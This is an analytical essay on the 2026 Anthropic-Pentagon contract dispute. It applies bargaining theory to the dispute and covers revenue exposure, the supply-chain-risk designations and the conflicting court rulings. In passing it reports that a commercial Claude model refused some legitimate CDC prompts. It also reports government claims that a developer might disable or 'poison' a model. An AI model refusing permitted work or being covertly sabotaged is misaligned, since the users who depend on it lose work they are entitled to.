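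Weapons makers are in a similar position because they can sell most of their products only to governments. In 1993, Pentagon leaders invited the heads of American defence firms to dinner and told them most of their companies would not survive the post-Cold War budget cuts. Within four years, 51 prime contractors had merged into five, according to the essay *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*.

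John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that power on one side of a market encourages the other side to build up power of its own, which he called countervailing power. One of his examples was the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which bought so many tyres that it paid 29% to 40% less than the market price. A government that faces a handful of frontier developers can try the same approach by pooling its agencies' purchases, as GSA does.

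Galbraith also thought that countervailing power fades when demand is strong, because a seller with more orders than it can fill doesn't need its biggest customer. Frontier developers in 2026 were nearly in that position, and most of their money came from sources other than the state. Bowne notes that private industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas the federal government funded many earlier military technologies.

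### When size helps the buyer

A large buyer can pay more or less than a small one, depending on how the supplier's costs change with volume. Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder explained why in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999). Suppose two agencies each want a model that is worth 100 to them. The developer is short of capacity, so the first agency costs 10 to supply and the second costs 30. Each agency expects the other to sign, so each bargains over the more expensive contract. The surplus on that contract is 70, and an equal split gives a price of 65. If the agencies negotiate as one buyer, the surplus is 200 − 40 = 160 and they pay 120, or 60 each, which saves each of them 5. If the first agency instead cost 30 to supply and the second cost 10, each would pay 55 when negotiating separately and 60 when negotiating together.

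Now suppose the first agency costs 30 to supply, because the developer has to build a secure version, and the second costs only 10. If they negotiate separately, each agency bargains over a contract that costs the developer 10, and each pays 55. Together they still pay 60 each, because a joint buyer can't leave the cost of the secure version to someone else. Chipty and Snyder estimated which of these patterns fit American cable television. They found that merging weakened cable operators' bargaining position with programme suppliers, and concluded that the operators probably merged for efficiency.

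In *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (2003), Roman Inderst and Christian Wey reached a similar result, in which larger buyers gain if the supplier's unit costs rise with output. The Pentagon could hardly benefit in this way, because a customer that accounts for less than 1% of a developer's sales has almost no effect on its unit costs.

A buyer's size can also make it cheaper to switch suppliers. *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* (Inderst and Wey, 2011) analyses buyers who must pay a fixed cost to switch. Suppose a replacement model is worth 65 to each agency, and testing and integrating it costs 25 however many agencies use it. An agency acting alone would gain 40 by switching, no more than it gets at the usual price of 60. Two agencies that share the cost would gain 52.5 each, so the developer has to cut its price to 47.5 to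 keep them. This advantage does apply to the Pentagon, which can certify a model once and use it across the armed forces. Its size probably helped it more by making Claude cheaper to replace than by making its payments important to Anthropic.

### What the same refusal costs different suppliers

Suppose the price is fixed at 60 and dropping a restriction would leave the supplier worse off by 15. If the supplier refuses, it may keep the contract with the restriction or lose the contract. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of losing the contract, multiplied by what the supplier would lose without it, is less than 15.

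A developer that sells a general model to many private customers normally gains 40 from the state's contract. If it is short of computing capacity, it can sell the same capacity to a private customer and gain, say, 30, so it loses only 10 when the state leaves.

A government-only version has no such second buyer. If the developer has already spent 12 of its 20 on that version, losing the sale would leave it 60 − 8 = 52 worse off, since it would save only the 8 it has not yet spent.

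A specialised defence firm loses the same 52, and it may also have to close laboratories and pay severance to staff it can't use elsewhere. If that costs another 48, the total loss is 100.

| Supplier | Loss if the state leaves | Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of losing the contract is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model, short of capacity | 10 | Anything up to 100% |
| General model, spare capacity | 40 | Below 37.5% |
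| Government-only version, already built | 52 | Below 29% |
| Specialised defence firm | 100 | Below 15% |

Anthropic sold both a general model and Claude Gov, so its position was somewhere between those of the general developer and the developer with a government-only version. Its overall dependence on government was much closer to OpenAI's than to an established military supplier's.

| Company | Government's share of revenue | What the figure covers |
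| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% | Government contracts |
| Palantir | 53.7% | Government customers, 2025 |
| SpaceX | About 7% | NASA only, 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5% | Estimate without a stated source |
| Anthropic | 2% | Estimate without a stated source |

The SpaceX figure comes from Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he expected revenue of about $15.5 billion that year, including $1.1 billion from NASA. The figure leaves out Pentagon work, so the true share is higher. The other figures are from *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic are rough at best. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report a government share, but it took in more than $400 billion in 2025. A $200 million award spread over two years would be about 0.02% of that per year.

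The same award would be about 0.8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and 2.2% of Anthropic's. By this measure, the developer that refused had more to lose than either of these competitors. The differences are small enough that other factors, such as conviction or fear of losing staff, could easily outweigh them.

Government customers provided 58.2% of Palantir's revenue in 2021, and their share fell as its commercial business grew. This counts against the essay's claim that defence money changes companies in one direction only. The essay bases that claim on government contracts being long and predictable, while commercial customers come and go. It also stresses that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for 2026, up from $1.8 billion the year before. That request looked enormous beside Anthropic's revenue in February, but by the autumn the company was taking in more than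 $13.4 billion every three months.

### Anthropic's exposure

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that an amended version added third-quarter revenue of almost $17.0 billion. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue reached $200 million, the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, about every 26 hours.

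The Pentagon was a large customer for Anthropic. Only about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and the agreement could have been worth ten times that. But with that many large customers, Anthropic did not depend on any one of them to survive.

The agreement understates what Anthropic expected to earn from governments. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises executives' March court statements. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector business, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He said that annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January. The company had expected public-sector revenue to exceed half a billion dollars in 2026 and reach several billion within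 five years. Half a billion dollars was about 3.6% of the company's run-rate revenue in February, but only about 0.7% of its annualised third-quarter revenue.

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave the largest estimate, saying that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That means at least $2 billion, which is 20 times the average yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Nearly all of Anthropic's exposure therefore came from the government's influence over other customers.

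### Contractors, cloud partners and nervous customers

Rao expected to lose between 50% and 100% of the revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. Contractors drop a supplier more readily when more of their own business comes from the state. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the designation because it did not rely on any single model, Fortune (2026) reported. Such a firm would lose very little by dropping Claude but could lose nearly all its business by angering its main customer. Microsoft, which has a huge civilian business, decided after a legal review that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. It also drafted a court brief supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency order (Microsoft, 2026).

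Microsoft had commercial reasons to take Anthropic's side. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing. Even spread over 20 years, that would be more than $13 billion a year. The Pentagon's main cloud programme placed $3.9 billion of orders with those three companies and Oracle over three years, or about $1.3 billion a year. By October, Anthropic was therefore a much bigger cloud customer than that programme. Some of its commitments were probably made after March, but they give the cloud companies a strong reason to resist any future order to cut Anthropic off.

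Smaller software firms had less choice. The design company Figma had built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that it might lose government sales if the ban continued and it could not find a suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

The dispute also worried customers with no obvious connection to the military. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that more than 100 business customers had asked about the risks of being associated with the company. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology firm halved a $10 million one. A partner switched to another model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue, about as much as a year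 of the Pentagon agreement was worth.

Anthropic had an incentive to emphasise such losses, because a company seeking an emergency order must show serious harm. But the statements named specific contracts, and the government did not dispute them when the case came before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for judgment. The broad forecast is much less certain than the individual losses because it depended on how many customers would interpret the ban in the strictest way.

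### What made refusing cheaper

Computing capacity was scarce in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. When a developer in this position loses a customer, it can rent less of the expensive capacity or use it to serve another customer, so it loses much less than the price of the lost customer's contract.

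For the Pentagon agreement, this saving was probably small. Models on classified networks run on secured hardware that Anthropic could not simply offer to a bank, and losing an agreement worth $100 million a year would free very little capacity for a company its size. Scarce capacity did more to offset the loss of ordinary business customers, who use the same computers as everyone else.

Refusing also attracted consumers. *Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk by Pentagon*, a news report from early March, quoted Anthropic's chief product officer as saying that "more than a million people" were signing up. At $20 a month, the price of Claude's standard individual subscription, about 417,000 new subscribers would bring in as much revenue as the Pentagon agreement. Many people who sign up never pay, and those who do pay also use computing capacity. Consumers could still plausibly have replaced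 the revenue from the agreement, but they could hardly have replaced billions in business revenue.

The effect of losing staff is harder to measure but may have been the most important. The agreement made up 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue. If conceding had driven away enough researchers to reduce revenue by more than that, Anthropic would have lost more by conceding than by refusing. A delay to one important model could easily have reduced revenue that much. Pentagon officials also seem to have thought that staff opinion mattered. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that they believed Amodei's public refusal was meant to impress his own employees and engineers at competing companies, and feared it would make those companies harder to work with.

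In the lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies signed a court brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology. Concern therefore extended beyond Anthropic, though signing a brief is much easier than resigning. Nobody knows how many people would have left Anthropic if it had conceded.

Investors now have little power to demand a concession. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The founders receive that voting share only shortly before the share sale is completed, so it did not protect Amodei in February, but it should make the next refusal easier to sustain.

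### Would blacklisting have been ruinous?

Anthropic grew fastest just after the dispute. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Existing customers also stayed, and by the end of September they were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

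The third-quarter slowdown had other likely causes. Price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames a period when the company's models were less impressive than its competitors'.

Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, so these figures do not show that the dispute did it no harm. A judge also suspended the government's main measures on 26 March, before most customers had to decide whether to leave. The growth therefore shows that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's business and some weeks of alarm, but it is much weaker evidence of what a full ban would have done.

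Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue. If costs had stayed the same, the company would have had to lose about $2.5 billion of revenue a quarter, or $10 billion a year, to wipe that out. Rao's "multiple billions" probably meant less than that. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

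The danger looked greater in March. A loss of $2 billion would have exceeded 40% of the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic still had to raise large sums from investors who might have been deterred. Rao told the court that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive. Executives had good reason to fear severe damage, though the forecast looks too pessimistic in hindsight.

The share sale planned for November also suggests that the dispute had not cut Anthropic off from investors' money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the Pentagon dispute (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).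 On 17 November, it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $61 billion at the middle of that range (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic and its banks would hardly have planned a sale of that size if they had expected the dispute to frighten investors away, though a proposed price doesn't prove demand and reflects many things besides the Pentagon.

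A ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which Hegseth announced in February, could still have been ruinous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so Anthropic would have lost much of its computing capacity and an important sales channel. New customers and cash would not have quickly replaced these.

Refusing may also become more expensive as Anthropic secures more capacity. By November, the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time, according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have to pay for computers it doesn't need, and each lost contract will cost it nearly the contract's full price.

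## What changes when the buyer can also punish or compel?

When an ordinary customer walks away, the supplier loses only that customer's business. A government can also bar the supplier from other customers' work or order it to deliver. John Nash added threats to his bargaining theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), three years after the paper that produced the equal split.

### Bargaining with threats

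In Nash's first model, each side goes without a deal if the talks fail. In his second, each side first announces what it will do to the other if they fail to agree, and then both state their demands independently. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise, both must carry out their threats. When the two sides can pay each other in money, they again split the gains equally, but they now measure those gains against what each would get if both threats were carried out.

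Suppose that if the developer refuses a deal, the state can impose a loss of 50 on it while losing 20 itself. If the talks fail, the state ends up at −20 and the developer at −50. A deal with a surplus of 80 therefore leaves them 80 + 20 + 50 = 150 better off in total than if the talks fail, or 75 each. The state gets −20 + 75 = 55 and the developer gets −50 + 75 = 25, compared with 40 each without the threat. The threat lowers the price from 60 to 45 without the state having to carry it out.

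If the state loses 60 by punishing, a deal leaves the two sides 190 better off in total than a fight, or 95 each. The state then gets 35 and the developer 45, so the threat backfires. In general, a threat shifts the split by half the difference between the loss it would inflict on the developer and the loss the state would take by carrying it out. A well-informed state would never choose this threat, but a state might make it by announcing a punishment before working out its own loss.

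The developer can make threats too. If a lawsuit and a refusal to help would leave the state a further 15 worse off and the developer a further 5 worse off, the state's share falls from 55 to 50 and the developer's rises from 25 to 30.

Nash assumed that both sides are bound by their threats. Without that assumption, the state has little reason to punish a developer that has already refused, since it would lose 20 and get nothing from that developer. But a government usually deals with several suppliers. If punishing one makes three others each accept a clause worth 10 to the state, the state gains 30 and loses 20.

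### When the restriction has no price

In the earlier case, the price is fixed at 60 and dropping a restriction leaves the developer worse off by 15. With no punishment, the developer loses 40 if the state leaves, so it should refuse as long as the chance of losing the contract is below 37.5%. A punishment of 50 raises that loss to 90 and lowers the limit to about 17%. A developer that puts its chance of losing the contract at 25% would have refused before, but now drops the restriction.

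Now suppose that dropping the restriction would be as bad for the developer as losing 200. Accepting the state's terms would leave it at 40 − 200 = −160, so it refuses unless the punishment is greater than 160. Above that, it signs a contract that leaves it much worse off than if it had never met the state. A developer that won't allow the use at any price refuses however large the punishment is, although a larger punishment hurts it more.

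The state may still get a discount from such a developer. If the restriction costs the state 20, the original threat lowers the price from 50 to 35, but the restriction stays. That would be a poor result for the Pentagon, which wanted the clause much more than a cheaper contract.

A public threat can also make conceding more harmful to the developer, because staff and customers see the concession as surrender. If the developer loses 30 instead of 15 by conceding under threat, it should refuse as long as the chance of losing the contract is below 33%, so the punishment has lost most of its effect. However, investors may be willing to trade away a restriction that the chief executive will not, and a punishment that endangers the company gives them a reason to intervene.

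### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth ended the meeting of 24 February with two threats. If Anthropic did not accept his terms by the deadline, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who described the meeting in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), thought the threats contradicted each other, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The first threat gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing, while the second would have made its consent unnecessary.

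The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them first. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that it already had the model and was only asking for different contract terms. That reply has some merit, because both restrictions were contractual. It would be weaker if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to train a new model that refused less. The courts never decided the question, because Hegseth did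 not carry out this threat.

Compulsion also works better on an existing model than on a future one. A company can hand over a finished model under protest, but forcing its researchers to do their best work on the next one is much harder. In the running example, at a fixed price of 60, the state gains 40 without the restriction and 20 with it. Forcing the developer to comply is therefore worthwhile only if lawsuits, delays and half-hearted engineering reduce the state's gain by less than 20.

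### The order, the ban and the two designations

On 27 February the government chose exclusion instead. President Trump ordered it to stop using Anthropic's technology and, in the same order, threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes.

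The two powers came from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. An analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, in September 2025.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of enactment | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
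| Possible reach | Defense Department contracts | All federal contracts |
| Where a supplier can sue | District court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set it aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Both statutes required Hegseth to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Neither let him forbid a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

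### The government's case

The government argued that a military can't depend on a supplier that might stop its product from doing what commanders need. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, made this case in a four-page memorandum, writing that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the Maduro operation had raised concern that the company might disable its software.

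The argument applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith. A developer trains its judgments into every new version of a model, and a customer can't test that version on every operation it may later plan. The next version might refuse a task the last one performed, and the developer might add new prohibitions. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Ending Anthropic's own contract would also have left Claude in other contractors' products, so the government said it needed a measure that reached subcontractors.

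The other part of the case is that the people who make military decisions should answer to voters. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the laws and provides the money, but they cannot remove the head of an AI company. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use overrides a decision that belongs to elected officials and the people they appoint. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier that its missions depend on.

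Amodei agreed with part of this. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His lawyers replied that a government that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it.

The government's arguments strongly support removing Claude from military systems. They give much less support to the wider measures, under which the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude and a company that made parts for the Navy could not have used it for payroll.

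### The August ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first. She set aside the designation and the ban on contractors, and granted a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the measures.

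The difference between a customer and a sovereign was important to Lin's reasoning. Courts give the government more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when it is only using its power to award or end contracts. Lin held that the government had gone beyond that power by barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling private companies to boycott it. In her view, the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other AI companies and defence contractors. That would also explain why it was willing to accept the downsides of punishing a company that had already refused.

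Lin found that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on contract terms. She also found the evidence thin. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government stopped defending that claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

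The process was also flawed. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin found no sign that officials had considered milder measures.

The ruling did not force the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts. The agencies lost mainly because of why and how they had acted, so they could still stop using Claude for ordinary reasons. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

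The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and law firms had warned clients to reconsider their ties with the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban by quietly refusing future contracts to firms that ignored it. An unlawful punishment can therefore do harm until a court stops it. Anthropic waited about a month for its first injunction. If the loss of 50 built up evenly over 25 months, an injunction after one month would limit the loss to 2. Real losses probably come faster at the start, because nervous customers leave before a court rules.

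### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Lin had described one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, but the D.C. Circuit considered the possibility of such refusals enough.

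FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so the risk could exist even if Anthropic had no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

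Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch or other way to access a deployed model. The court's majority answered that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Control over the next version is also the developer's main source of leverage once a model is installed. The court therefore allowed the government to treat that leverage as a security risk.

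The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. On free speech, the judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

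### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The court also had less to review, because the contractor ban and the president's order to all agencies were part of Lin's case.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motives, and the statutes don't explain why. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the officials' public statements and in Michael's memorandum, where he complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over a contract term and was more deferential on national security. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains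 AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The disagreement about motive also affects how well such a threat works, because a threat gives the state leverage only if the developer can avoid the punishment by conceding. The government told Lin that it feared tampering regardless of its rights under the contract. She took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she was right, the designation gave Anthropic no reason to sign. The D.C. Circuit instead tied the exclusion to the refusal itself, which suggests a supplier can avoid the same treatment by accepting the clause.

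### The dissent and the rehearing request

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", and concluded that FASCSA covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. If the state can lawfully punish each refusal, suppliers would find it much harder to keep a restriction by all insisting on it, because each would have another reason to give in before the others do.

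CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so its opposition to the ruling is unsurprising. The risk it describes is nonetheless real, because under the majority's reading any supplier that trains its model to refuse certain requests might qualify. The government must still find that no milder measure is reasonably available, but that requirement did not protect Anthropic.

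On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also said that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that the majority had ignored the Pentagon's hostile words about Anthropic's views. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicted that the full court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. That is a fairly small sample for a forecast, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

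### How large is the lawful threat?

The rulings allow some of the measures the government announced in February but not others. To see how this affects bargaining, suppose the developer's loss of 50 has three parts: 10 from exclusion from Pentagon work, 10 from exclusion from other government work, and 30 from a ban on contractors' dealings with it. Suppose also that the state loses 4 for every 10 it makes the developer lose.

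| What the state does if the developer refuses | Loss to the developer | Cost to the state | State's share of the 80 | Developer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops buying | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Excludes it from the Pentagon's supply chain | 10 | 4 | 43 | 37 |
| Excludes it from all federal work | 20 | 8 | 46 | 34 |
| Also bans contractors from dealing with it | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |

Lin's ruling alone leaves the state roughly in the first row. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the second row. It may also allow the third, because FASCSA gives the same power to the heads of other agencies, who could make their own findings about the same supplier. They would probably need better reasons than the Pentagon did, since few of them run military operations. Neither ruling allows the fourth row.

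A threat is weaker if a court might block it. If there is a 60% chance that a judge immediately blocks the full ban, the developer's expected loss falls from 50 to 20 and the state's falls from 20 to 8. Excluding the developer from all federal work, with no chance of being blocked, would produce the same losses. The D.C. Circuit therefore gave the government a threat that is smaller than the one it made in February but more credible.

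The harm to Anthropic can extend beyond the designation's legal scope. The designation bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April, but not on other work. Even so, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses Claude in both its military and its civilian work may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove it keeps the two separate. Each company that does so adds to Anthropic's loss at little cost to the government.

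Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A developer that keeps quiet would lose one way of making a red line believable in negotiations, because it could no longer point to staff and customers who had seen it refuse.

### Export controls and the cost of punishment

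The government can also hurt a developer with export controls, which are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict transfers of technology for reasons of national security or foreign policy. It also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary judicial review that Anthropic used against the section 3252 designation. A developer can still bring constitutional claims, such as a claim that the government retaliated against it for its speech.

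These export controls can disrupt business at home too. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a developer that can't separate its foreign users from the rest may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) then lost access to Mythos 5. The episode shows how cutting off a supplier can hurt the state. The Pentagon had agreements with eight other suppliers by then, but they were little help to an agency whose officials had argued that Mythos would be hard to do without. The controls may have had nothing to do with the contract dispute, since Hegseth had not threatened them in February and a government can have security reasons for restricting a powerful model.

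Suppose the state loses 20 by punishing the developer when it has already replaced the developer's model, and another 40 when some agencies still depend on the newest version. The total loss of 60 is the case in which the threat backfires and the developer ends up with 45. A technical lead therefore helps a developer both by making the state's alternatives less attractive and by increasing the state's loss from punishment.

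The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks. The loss of access may have been one reason, but the timing alone can't show that, because officials may have been satisfied on other points.

A state can reduce the harm a ban does to itself by exempting its own agencies, as the president's June memorandum did for the NSA's use of Mythos. But exemptions make it harder to argue in court that the supplier is dangerous. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

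Delay has a similar drawback. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it meanwhile, which spared commanders a sudden loss. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this contradicted the claim that Claude was too risky for contractors to use. The delay also gave Anthropic time to obtain its first injunction while the military still relied on Claude.

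## Did refusal change the terms in the Anthropic dispute?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Pentagon work, so refusing did not win it better terms in any signed agreement. The refusal may still have changed the Pentagon's offers or improved the terms another developer got. Much of the negotiation is on record because the lawsuit made public the emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Accounts of the last few days rely more on leaks and unnamed sources.

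### The offers up to the deadline

Anthropic made most of the early concessions, giving up nearly all its restrictions in the autumn talks. The Pentagon had already worked under the two remaining restrictions for two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon consistently praised Claude during that time.

Michael described a much less flexible company in a podcast interview, transcribed by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. He said the contracts he inherited barred Claude from battlefield management and missile defence. He recalled asking Anthropic about a drone swarm attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers, and being told they could probably work something out. When he asked about a hypersonic missile that left two minutes to respond, he said, they told him to call. He said Anthropic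 later denied this, but that 20 people on his side had heard it.

His sworn declaration describes the same proposal more soberly, as an offer to consider exceptions in real time. The offer was almost useless to a commander with two minutes to decide, and it left the final decision to the supplier, though Anthropic may have seen it as flexible.

The emails show Michael and Amodei both trying to agree on wording. In January, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed set of guardrails, which he said came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. Michael called Amodei's position "just not workable" and offered one more chance to agree on principles. He also refused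 to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, which ruled out an obvious compromise. By 15 February the two sides were exchanging legal drafts, and Amodei worried that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in them (email published in Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*).

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the 24 February meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and then set his deadline. An unnamed person quoted in PBS's *AP report* also described a cordial meeting at which Amodei would not change his position on the two restrictions.

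The Pentagon then sent new contract language. In a statement quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), Anthropic complained that the offer came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked. Amodei told Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

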